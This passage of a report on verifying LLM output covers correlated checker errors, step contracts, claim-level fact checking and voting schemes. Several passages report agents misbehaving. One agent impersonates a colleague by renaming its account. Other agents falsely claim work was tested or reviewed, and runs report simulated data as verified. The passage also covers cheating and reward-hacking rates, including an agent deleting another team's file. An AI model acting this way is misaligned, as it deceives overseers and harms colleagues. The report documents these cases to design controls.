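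Several studies have measured how much models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reports that on one leaderboard, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a figure of 87% for questions about Colombian law. On those questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of them. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because a multiple-choice question offers few wrong answers.

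Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and a standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

When all nine gave the same verdict, that verdict was right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings.

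The top three judges on RuVerBench had less overlap in their errors, at 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding runs, which Peng and colleagues call surprisingly low. But these judges made few errors, so unrelated errors would have overlapped even less, by about 4% and 7% according to a rough estimate from their scores.

### Does a different model family help?

The usual remedy is to take the checker from a different family, meaning a different line of models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested it with 37 open models by measuring

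gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, more when it checked those of another model in its family, and most when it checked those of a model from a different family. The more closely the checker's own solutions resembled the other model's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Checking helped more on mathematics and logic than on factual recall.

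Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six small open models on questions about medical images and found that the models were strongly biased towards accepting their own errors. When the models checked their answers in a fresh session, they accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average. In a second test, each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was the checker's own.

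A checker from another model family may not be much better than a different model from the same family. Gorbett and colleagues compared same-family and cross-family pairs among 15 open models. Choosing from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of extracting the verdicts, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The benefit is small because the first term in their formula, *p₁p₂*, depends only on how often each model errs, and a less accurate checker can cancel out the gain from a lower correlation. Across individual pairs, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

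The exact figures may not carry over to ordinary checkers. Those verdicts came from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations, and the models judged fixed claims instead of each other's work.

Song's experiment gives similar evidence. It used 30 pieces of code and text by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, with a difference small enough to be chance, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The scoring may also have put Claude at a disadvantage, because it matched Korean keywords and many of Claude's reviews were in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

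Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on open-ended mathematics, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors more easily when they came from Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching its own errors. A small model from another company may therefore be an unreliable check on a leading one. It makes more sense to rule out the model that wrote the answers, test a few other strong models on a sample of its real errors, and keep the one that accepts the fewest errors without rejecting too many correct answers.

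### What the checker should see

Giving the checker the source document has a larger and more consistent effect than changing the model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges of different strengths on whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims. Without the document, their balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7%, not far above guessing. With it, they scored between 77.5% and 79.5%.

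Much of that improvement came from fewer false alarms. The share of supported claims that the judges wrongly rejected fell from 43% to 15%, and on another dataset fewer false alarms accounted for the whole improvement. A checker given the contract should therefore reject far fewer good records, but the number of bad records it accepts may fall by less.

Access to the source is also one reason a model can usefully check its own work. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a checker with the same weights as the writer can still find errors, because it concentrates on one claim and can look up evidence the writer overlooked. A fresh session may help little by itself. In Song's data, on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session where it had written the work, a difference that was not significant.

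Whether to hide the writer's reasoning depends on the checker. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models judge Qwen3-8B's answers to factual questions. Of those answers, 23.2% were right. The table gives the results separately for wrong and right answers, as a share of each group.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, reasoning hidden | Wrong answers accepted, reasoning shown | Right answers rejected, reasoning hidden | Right answers rejected, reasoning shown |
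|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Seeing the reasoning led the weak judge to accept more answers and the strongest judge to reject more, both right and wrong. When DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger writer, produced the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers. The judges had to answer without reasoning first, so current models with thinking on may do better. Hiding the reasoning from the judge still seems the safer default until a test on the company's own documents shows otherwise.

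Some wrappers hide the answer too and ask the checker to solve the problem again. Jin and colleagues found that this reproduced the original error, or one compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. They had more success with a narrower test, which the same model carries out in three stages:

1. The model answers again without seeing the first answer. If the two differ, it writes a neutral question that would tell them apart.
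2. A fresh session answers that question from the image, without seeing either answer.
3. Another session decides which of the two answers the observation supports, and the wrapper keeps the original only if it wins.

For example, if one answer about a contract were 30 days and the other 90, the question might be "What period does the clause on ending the contract give?" This method lowered the share of wrong answers accepted by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that also worked independently of the proposed answer. An earlier version caught 23.9% of wrong approvals but also overturned 12.1% of correct ones. If right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones, as they should in routine contract work, a test with those rates would overturn more correct approvals than wrong ones.

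### Letting the checker abstain

The wrapper can offer the checker "can't tell" as a third answer, but *PhantomFill* showed that many models rarely use such an option. The wrapper could instead treat disagreement between two checkers as a sign of uncertainty, but in the study by Gorbett and colleagues, the second model disagreed with only about 40% of the better model's errors.

The wrapper can also estimate how reliable each verdict is and withhold the doubtful ones. An obvious measure is the probability the model gave to the word "yes" or "no". Qi and colleagues found it almost useless for verdicts in JSON, because it was above 0.999 more than 99% of the time, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Their method, VERDI, examines the written analysis that comes with the verdict and needs no further model calls. It computes three main signals:

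- step-verdict alignment = steps that agree with the verdict / steps that reach a conclusion
- claim-level margin = claims on the majority side / all claims
- evidence grounding = the share of quoted text that is really in the source, with longer quotations counting for more

Suppose a checker examines four claims in a contract summary, finds three supported and one unsupported, and rejects the summary. The alignment is 1/4 and the margin is 3/4. One unsupported claim is a good reason to reject a summary, even though the low alignment might suggest the verdict is wrong. To interpret the signals, VERDI feeds them, with four simpler features such as length and the number of hedging words, into a small statistical model fitted to verdicts that people have marked right or wrong.

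Qi and colleagues measured the result by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Material | Token probability, GPT-4.1-mini | VERDI, GPT-4.1-mini | VERDI, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.371 | 0.717 | 0.755 |
| General factual claims | 0.523 | 0.737 | 0.662 |
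| Scientific claims | 0.511 | 0.910 | 0.798 |

For three small Qwen models, VERDI scored between 0.56 and 0.70. That is far from cleanly separating right from wrong verdicts, but it can still help decide which ones a person should review. On three of Indeed's own criteria, sending the least certain 17% to 23% of verdicts to people would have caught 71% to 88% of the errors. Those figures use the best cut-off for each criterion, so results on new material would probably be somewhat worse.

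VERDI scored 0.459 with GPT-4.1-mini on whether a text overpromises, slightly worse than guessing. The checker has little to quote or count for that criterion. Whether a liability cap is acceptable is a similar question, so this kind of confidence estimate may be least reliable for the field where the company most needs it.

### What a written rationale proves

VERDI works when a checker's reasons conflict with its verdict, but often they don't. On the general factual claims, 59% of GPT-4.1-mini's errors came with an alignment of at least 0.8, meaning that its steps supported the wrong conclusion. *C2-Faith* (2026) reports that when the model o4-mini wrongly accepted a faulty step in an argument, it wrote that the step "directly follows" or was "a valid next step", so someone who read only the rationale would see a confident approval.

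A model generates its rationale like any other text, and nothing in that process records what determined the verdict. If the schema puts the rationale before the verdict, the rationale can influence the verdict, but so can other things. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth's orbit, at the start of a writer's reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers were the same. These judges gave no rationales, but a plausible one could easily have discussed the evidence without mentioning the inserted sentences.

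A rationale is still useful as a list of claims to check. If the checker writes that clause 14.2 limits liability to a year's fees, code can confirm that the clause exists and a lawyer can read it in a minute. The clause then gives the lawyer a reason to accept or reject the verdict, whether or not the checker used it to reach that verdict.

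## Splitting a task into steps that can be checked

Checks work best on one narrow question at a time, but most tasks are broader than that. Engineers can divide the work before the model starts, so that each step produces something a check can accept or reject. This can stop an error before later steps build on it. They can also let the model write a whole text, such as a summary of a case file, then split it into single claims and check each one. This method doesn't require knowing how the model wrote the text.

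### Writing a step contract

For the supplier's contract, the work might have five steps:

1. Code divides the document, including its annexes and amendments, into numbered clauses.
2. A model marks the clauses that concern renewal, notice or liability.
3. A model extracts the renewal date, the notice period and the liability cap from those clauses.
4. Code calculates the last day to cancel.
5. A model compares the cap with the company's rule and returns "approve", "reject" or "refer".

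Each step gets a step contract, which states what the step receives, what it must return and what test its output has to pass. A useful one also covers what happens after a failure and what the wrapper saves. For the notice period in step 3, it might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | The full text and number of every clause that step 2 marked as concerning renewal or notice |
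| Output schema | An amount, a unit, the supporting sentence, its clause number, and a status of "found", "not stated" or "unclear" |
| Acceptance test | For "found", the sentence is in that clause and contains the amount and unit, and a model checker confirms that it concerns stopping the renewal |
| Action on failure | One retry for the failed fields only, then a person; never a default value |
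| Saved state | The document version, the input, the output, each test result and the number of attempts |

Each step's input needs care because the step can use only what the wrapper gives it. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) had a model divide problems into sub-problems and solve each one without seeing the original. If the model got the notation for passing on an earlier result wrong, the next sub-problem could read "Reverse the following list:" with no list after it. A missing amendment would be harder to notice than a missing list.

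Steps also have to fit together. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give a condition for two consecutive controls that works equally well for steps:

Γ ∧ *Gᵢ* ⊨ *Aᵢ₊₁*

Here *Gᵢ* is what one step guarantees, *Aᵢ₊₁* is what the next step assumes, Γ is whatever holds in the background, and ⊨ means "logically implies". Step 4 assumes the notice period is the one in force. Step 3 guarantees only that the period appears in a clause step 2 marked. If step 2 missed an amendment that extends the period from 30 to 90 days, steps 3 and 4 still pass and the company cancels two months too late. An engineer who writes down the assumption can at least see where a check is missing. Code could, for example, send every clause containing "amend" or "notice" to step 3, whether or not the model marked it.

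A step that fails should return an explicit error. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. In Wang and colleagues' own data, the provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge in 26 of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

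Saved state lets the wrapper resume after a crash without repeating finished steps. If someone uploads a corrected page, the wrapper can also rerun only the steps that used it. Retrying is riskier when a step acts on the outside world. If the wrapper emails a cancellation notice and crashes before the confirmation arrives, a simple retry sends the notice again. In UndoBench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, simple retries after a lost confirmation repeated the action in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when each action had an identifier that let the receiving system ignore repeats.

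### Fixed sequences and agents that plan their own steps

The five steps above form a fixed sequence, and ordinary code controls which step runs next. An agent instead chooses each action after receiving the result of the previous one.

With a fixed sequence, engineers can write every acceptance test in advance and try the whole process on old contracts. A mistake in the sequence affects every contract, but this also makes it easier to find. A fixed sequence is weak when a contract needs a step nobody planned, for example because it refers to general terms in a separate document. An agent could find that document.

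Agents can also do much better than single constrained calls on long documents, as Claude Code did in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. But a fixed sequence of steps that read the document a few pages at a time might have closed much of that gap.

An agent that chooses its own steps can also take actions that nobody thought to forbid. Wang and colleagues retell a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the address of a code repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. A schema check on each action would have found nothing wrong. Stopping the agent would have required a rule against changing accounts, a check on the recipient, or a limit on identical turns. A fixed sequence of steps would not have included renaming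 an account.

For routine contracts with known fields, a fixed sequence seems the better default. Wang and colleagues cite Agentless, a fixed workflow for repairing software, as evidence that simpler control can be preferable. Code can also run the outer sequence while an agent handles one step, such as searching for relevant clauses. The agent chooses how to search, but code still applies the acceptance test.

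### Where errors enter and which controls reach them

To find out where long tasks go wrong, Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, taken from two public collections. For each run, an instance of Claude read the full log and recorded the earliest error that led to the failure, any evidence against it, and the controls that could have caught it.

The errors occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and typically went undetected for another two thirds of it. In 42% of runs, the first error was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In 26% it was a fabrication, such as reporting a lookup that never took place, and in 11% it was an agent misreading or dropping something it had observed.

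In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those 68. One agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. A step contract should therefore specify which saved values to discard after a failure, as well as how often to retry. Going back to the state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have repeated the error after going back.

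The table shows how often Claude judged that each main control would have reached the error. Several controls could reach the same error, and the last column counts the runs in which each was the most direct control.

| Control | Share of runs reached | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| A model checker that reads evidence the agents didn't use | 74% | 11 runs |
| A statement of the task, fixed before work begins | 67% | 17 runs |
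| Checking a belief against the outside world before acting on it | 43% | 17 runs |
| A rule that stops a stalled run | 40% | 14 runs |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | 33% | 0 runs |
| Tests | 21% | 8 runs |

The fixed statement of the task records the required outcome, what is out of scope, what evidence the agents must provide, and the limits on their time and authority. It matters most for agents that revise their plans, because an agent that can also revise the acceptance criteria can lower them to fit its work. The task can also change by accident. In 12 of the 59 runs of a system called CaptainAgent, the error was present from the start, mostly because the managing agent had passed on a garbled or different task. A later check against the altered task could pass an answer that doesn't address the original request. The wrapper should therefore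 keep the original request and criteria outside the agents' conversation and run the final check against them.

These percentages can guide where to look, but they don't measure how well each control would work. Nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place, and no human annotators checked Claude's records. In the 88 runs that already had human labels, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human choice 59% of the time, although the two labels were defined slightly differently. The study covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often the same controls would have interrupted successful ones.

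### Checking a finished text claim by claim

A summary of a case file has no fields to check, but a wrapper can turn it into a list of claims. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) introduced this method. It split a text into atomic claims, each stating one fact, and marked each claim as supported or not supported by Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) searched Google for the evidence instead. VeriScore (2024) added a third label and left out unverifiable statements, such as opinions. VeriFastScore (2025) combined extracting and checking claims to save time, but went back to two labels.

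Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, used the method on a large scale. They had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked the articles in three stages:

1. A checker, GPT-4.1 nano, extracts up to ten claims from an article. Each claim must name its subject, state one thing about it and contain no opinion or hedging.
2. The software fetches evidence using only the subject's name, so the article's wording can't influence what it finds. It looks first in Wikipedia and, for a second measurement, in 133 selected web domains.
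3. The checker labels each claim as supported, refuted or insufficient, the last of which means that the evidence doesn't settle it.

For GPT-5 mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the checker found 68.4% of claims true, 1.2% false and 30.5% unverifiable. With only two labels, the last two groups would merge into one, and about 32% of claims would count as unsupported. A reader might then conclude that the model was wrong in a third of its claims, although the evidence contradicted very few. Leaving out the unverifiable claims is just as misleading:

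true / (true + false) = 68.4 / (68.4 + 1.2) ≈ 98%

The third label, unverifiable, also matters because refuted and unverifiable claims need different responses. The wrapper can send a refuted claim back for correction with the evidence against it. For an unverifiable claim, it has to find another source, delete the claim or ask a person. The label's meaning depends on the source. Wikipedia leaves out many true things, so an unverifiable claim in *LLMpedia* may well be true. A summary of a case file should contain only what is in the file, so a claim that the file doesn't support is a fault even if it is true.

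The 30.5% figure wouldn't carry over to such a summary, because these models wrote without any documents to draw on. It also depends on the sample. In a preliminary test on 500 articles, with the settings Saeed and Razniewski later adopted, only 6.0% of claims were unverifiable and 4.5% were false.

The checker's "refuted" label is the least certain of the three. A person reviewed 99 of the Wikipedia verdicts, 33 for each label, and counted only 24 false claims, so at least nine of the 33 "refuted" verdicts were wrong in the reviewer's view. The reviewer saw each verdict before deciding whether to agree with it, which may have made agreement more likely.

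### What the splitting gets wrong

That review covered verdicts on finished claims, so it can't reveal mistakes in how the checker extracted them. A claim can lose the context that made it true. For example, a summary might read, "The notice period is 30 days. It rises to 90 days after the first renewal." If the splitter makes the first sentence a separate claim, a checker may reject it because of the exception, although the summary was right. If the splitter takes "it" to mean the payment term, the checker will look for a fact that isn't in the summary.

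Some statements never reach the checker. With a limit of ten claims, at least 30 of the claims in a 40-claim article go unchecked, and the published rates cover only the claims the model selected. The rule against hedging creates a similar gap. "The supplier probably breached clause 7" may be the most important sentence in a summary, but a splitter that follows the rule must drop it or state it as fact.

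Splitting a task also causes errors, as it did in Yin's trial on mathematics problems. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues measured separate error rates for splitting a problem, solving the pieces and merging the results. Their main task was to pick out a given letter from each word in a list and join the letters. When Llama 3 70B had worked examples of the task, splitting didn't help on lists of fewer than 20 words, but it began to outperform the better of two unsplit methods somewhere between 20 and 50 words. When the model had only general examples, splitting began to outperform at between 10 and 20 words, though they compared it with only one unsplit method.

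On short lists, the model made so few mistakes that splitting and merging added more errors than they removed. Newer models can handle longer lists unaided, so splitting probably starts to help only on longer lists than before. Errors in the pieces often carried over into the merged answer, even though the merging prompt allowed the model to correct any mistakes it found. The next section covers how such errors accumulate and whether very small steps can contain them.

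### Errors that pass every check

#### Every part passes and the whole is wrong

A summary of a dispute between a landlord and a tenant might read: "The tenant stopped paying rent in May. The landlord cut off the heating in June." The file supports both sentences, but the landlord cut off the heating in June 2024 and the tenant stopped paying in May 2025. The summary makes the heating cutoff look like a response to the missing rent, when it came almost a year earlier. Because the error is in the relation between the two sentences, the checker can't find it by checking each one separately. Checking the whole summary at the end might catch it, but that again requires judging a long text all at once.

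#### An omission belongs to no step

If the summary leaves out the landlord's offer to settle, every claim in it can still be true. A wrapper can look for omissions by working in the other direction. It divides the case file into sections and asks, for each one, whether the summary left out anything important. Wang and colleagues propose a measure that would show whether those checks took place:

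coverage = required checks that ran in time / all required checks

Coverage of 100% means only that the wrapper checked every section on its list. The checks may still have been poor, or the list incomplete. Deciding whether the offer was important enough to include also takes judgement, so this method turns one large unverifiable question into many smaller ones.

#### Nobody checked the choice of split

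Engineers might split the question of whether a contract's liability terms are acceptable into two that a checker can answer from the contract: whether the cap is at least a year's fees, and whether it covers data breaches. A contract could pass both tests even though the supplier runs the company's only payment system, where a week's failure would cost far more than a year's fees, because neither question covers that loss. Whoever chose the two questions has in effect decided what "acceptable" means for every contract, probably without seeing most of them.

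A company can test a split by having lawyers judge some contracts as a whole and comparing their verdicts with the wrapper's. A disagreement may mean that a question is missing. But if the lawyers disagree with one another, the comparison can't show which split is right.

#### A step passes although nobody did the work

Wang and colleagues describe a multi-agent system that was fixing a fault in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. One agent wrote a test that opened an interactive window, which someone would have had to operate by hand. The only output was a message about fonts. The agent still reported that the problem was solved, and ended its report with "The above output is just an example". The planning agent thanked it for the results, declared the solution tested and closed the task.

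Agents also skip work without saying so. In a study that Wang and colleagues cite, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't disclose the gap.

Some agents cheat to pass a check. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its tests of what models can do, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security firm Gray Swan, compares 20 models by the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

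Gray Swan also counts harmful shortcuts, so those rates aren't the share of steps that would pass without the work being done. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. The estimates are also imprecise, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Even so, the gap between the best and worst models is so wide that a company should measure how often models cheat on its own steps before choosing one.

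Whether agents cheat also depends on what they know about the tests and what they see other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, although only 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. A wrapper should therefore keep some of its tests hidden from the agents and keep failed attempts out of any record that other agents read.

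For a step that runs code, the wrapper can also require an execution record and check it, instead of accepting the agent's report that the test passed. This would have caught the problem with the Matplotlib test, whose record contained only the message about fonts. Reading a case file leaves much weaker evidence, because a log can prove that the model received all 300 pages but not that it took page 212 into account.

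## How errors accumulate over steps and when voting corrects them

If each step of a task is right 99% of the time, the chance that every step is right is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of steps. That is 95% for the five steps of the contract task, 37% for 100 steps, and about 0.004%, or one run in 23,000, for 1,000 steps.

With *p* for the accuracy of a step, the number of steps that a system can finish with a chance of success *t* is

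steps = ln(*t*) / ln(*p*)

For a 50% chance of success (*t* = 0.5), a model can run for 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains in the length of task a model can complete.

The formula assumes that every step is equally accurate, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task because nothing later corrects it. In routine paperwork, one error often doesn't ruin the whole task, because a mistake in one supplier's contract doesn't affect the others. A batch of 1,000 contracts at 95% accuracy each produces about 50 bad records, and the other 950 are still usable. But accuracy can change over a long run.

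### Accuracy can fall as a run grows

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan and all the facts. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have completed 15 turns without a mistake 86% of the time.

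To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. As the share of errors rose, their accuracy fell, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models are trained to continue text plausibly, so they may continue a text full of mistakes with another mistake.

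Qwen3 models with thinking on didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, so it may be small in current models that think before replying. Showing only the most recent turns helped models without thinking. Asking them to recheck the running total had mixed results, because rechecking used up their context and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors. Step contracts protect models much as a shorter history does, if each step receives only checked values instead of the whole conversation.

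### One step per call and a vote on each

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe a system called MAKER that takes this isolation as far as it can go:

1. Each call to the model performs one step and receives only the information needed for it.
2. The software repeats the call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other.
3. It discards any reply that is too long or breaks the required format, and asks again.

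To calculate how often the vote succeeds, suppose that each reply is right with probability *p* and that all wrong replies give the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because wrong votes never split. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, and swap every vote. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead, and the original is (*p* / (1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely. Therefore

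step success = *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

For a task of *s* steps, every vote has to succeed, which gives

whole-task success = (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

At 99% accuracy per reply and *k* = 3, the term ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ is about 0.000001, so voting gives a wrong answer roughly once in a million steps. The table shows the chance of finishing the whole task at that accuracy.

| Lead required (*k*) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
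|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 90.3% | 0% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 36% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 99.999% | 99.0% |

Raising *k* by one adds about one call per step and divides the error rate by 99. Voting takes many more calls when accuracy is lower. If each reply is right only 60% of the time, a 95% chance of finishing 1,000 steps requires a lead of 25, which takes about 125 calls per step.

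Voting is also a reason why each call should cover only one step. If a call covers *m* steps, votes count together only when they match on all *m*, and the cost per step rises by a factor of 1 / *p*ᵐ⁻¹ for the same *k*. At 99% per-step accuracy, that factor is 2.7 for calls of 100 steps and about 23,000 for calls of 1,000 steps.

#### Discarding bad replies instead of repairing them

Meyerson and colleagues discard malformed replies, which most software tries to repair, because they found that replies with the wrong format or an unusual length often contained confused reasoning. In their experiment, replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter replies.

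Long replies were rare, so discarding them hardly changed average accuracy. It mattered more for repeated errors on the same step, which a voting system has to avoid. The first two votes were both wrong on fewer steps when the parser discarded malformed replies than when it repaired their format.

This is an argument against constrained decoding for steps that use voting. Masking forces a confused reply into the right format, which hides the evidence that the reply may be wrong. In Ray's tests of small models, it similarly turned malformed errors into well-formed ones. Meyerson and colleagues didn't test constrained decoding. But if a model rarely breaks the format without masking, it seems better to let it write freely and discard the few replies that fail validation.

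### A million steps without an error

The experiment used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without a thinking mode, because it had the lowest projected cost among the proprietary models they compared. They measured its accuracy on a random sample of steps and used the formula to calculate that *k* = 3 would give at least a 95% chance of success. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the same model without voting would have made about 1,000 mistakes.

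Nearly all steps needed only a few votes, but step 10,241 needed 18. In the published samples of wrong replies at that step, the model read the list of disks on one peg backwards. It took disk 14 to be on top when the top disk was 2, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. These replies made the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position in two ways. Because votes had to match exactly, the software counted them as two separate answers, which made it easier for the correct answer to pull ahead.

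A few lines of code could have rejected that move, since it puts a larger disk on a smaller one. MAKER's parser checked only the format and that every disk from 1 to 20 appeared once. The experiment was meant to test voting, so leaving out the size rule made sense. In a working wrapper, a deterministic check should come first, because it takes almost no compute and doesn't depend on the model being right most of the time.

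#### What the puzzle supplies and office work lacks

Every prompt contained the complete strategy, which consists of two rules for choosing the next move. The steps were all of the same kind, their number was known in advance, and each had one correct answer that the software could check for an exact match. Because code can compute that answer, the researchers could also measure *p* before the run. They describe the experiment as a test of execution rather than of the insight needed to make a plan.

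Parts of the contract task nearly meet these conditions. If the record stores the notice period as an amount and a unit, ten replies can agree exactly on "3" and "months". The vote should exclude the supporting sentence, because replies may quote different amounts of it.

Two summaries of a case file, though, will almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model decide whether two answers mean the same thing, but every vote then depends on a fallible model's judgment. Nobody has a complete list of steps for deciding whether a liability cap is acceptable. The company may also lack the labelled contracts it needs to measure *p*, and without them it can't tell whether voting will help.

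Meyerson and colleagues began to address tasks without a given plan by letting agents split multiplication problems into smaller ones and vote on the proposed splits. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. Because multiplication has exact answers, these results are little evidence of how well the method would work on summaries or judgements.

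### When the model is usually wrong about a step

If only 40% of replies are right and the rest share one wrong answer, the formula for *k* = 3 gives

0.4³ / (0.4³ + 0.6³) = 0.064 / 0.280 = 23%

With *k* = 5, success falls to 12%, which is worse than with a single reply. Voting tends to hurt when one wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If the 60% of replies that are wrong were scattered over many different answers, the right answer would still be the most common and voting would help.

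Average accuracy can hide such a step. Suppose a task has 168 steps, of which 167 are always right and one is right 40% of the time. Average accuracy is 99.6%, from which the whole-task formula for *k* = 3 predicts success 99.999% of the time. The true figure is 23%, because the task succeeds only if the vote on the unreliable step picks the right answer.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping. The puzzle has a row of 2*n* + 1 cells, with *n* red checkers on the left, *n* blue ones on the right and one empty cell between them. The player has to swap the two colours by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt explained the strategy and each call made one move.

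In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step. In Checkers Jumping, it was nearly always right on most steps, but once *n* reached 12, it was wrong more than half the time on a few. It consistently made the same errors on those steps, so voting selected them. The hard steps were largely different for different models, which suggests that a vote among several models might work better here than the studies of shared errors imply.

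#### Looking ahead

LEAD is Pushkin and Abbé's remedy. It treats disagreement as a sign of a hard step and then gives the model more context:

1. The model predicts the next move several times, usually *n* times. If all predictions agree, the software accepts the move.
2. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it.
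3. The software discards any sequence that conflicts with a move it has already accepted.
4. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote for the current move. The process repeats until one candidate leads by three.

The extra context helped because a step that was hard when the model started there could be easy when it started earlier. At *n* = 15, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

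The table shows the share of runs that solved the whole puzzle. "Voting" means MAKER's rule with a lead of three, but without discarding suspicious replies as MAKER does.

| Model | *n* | Moves | One call per move | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
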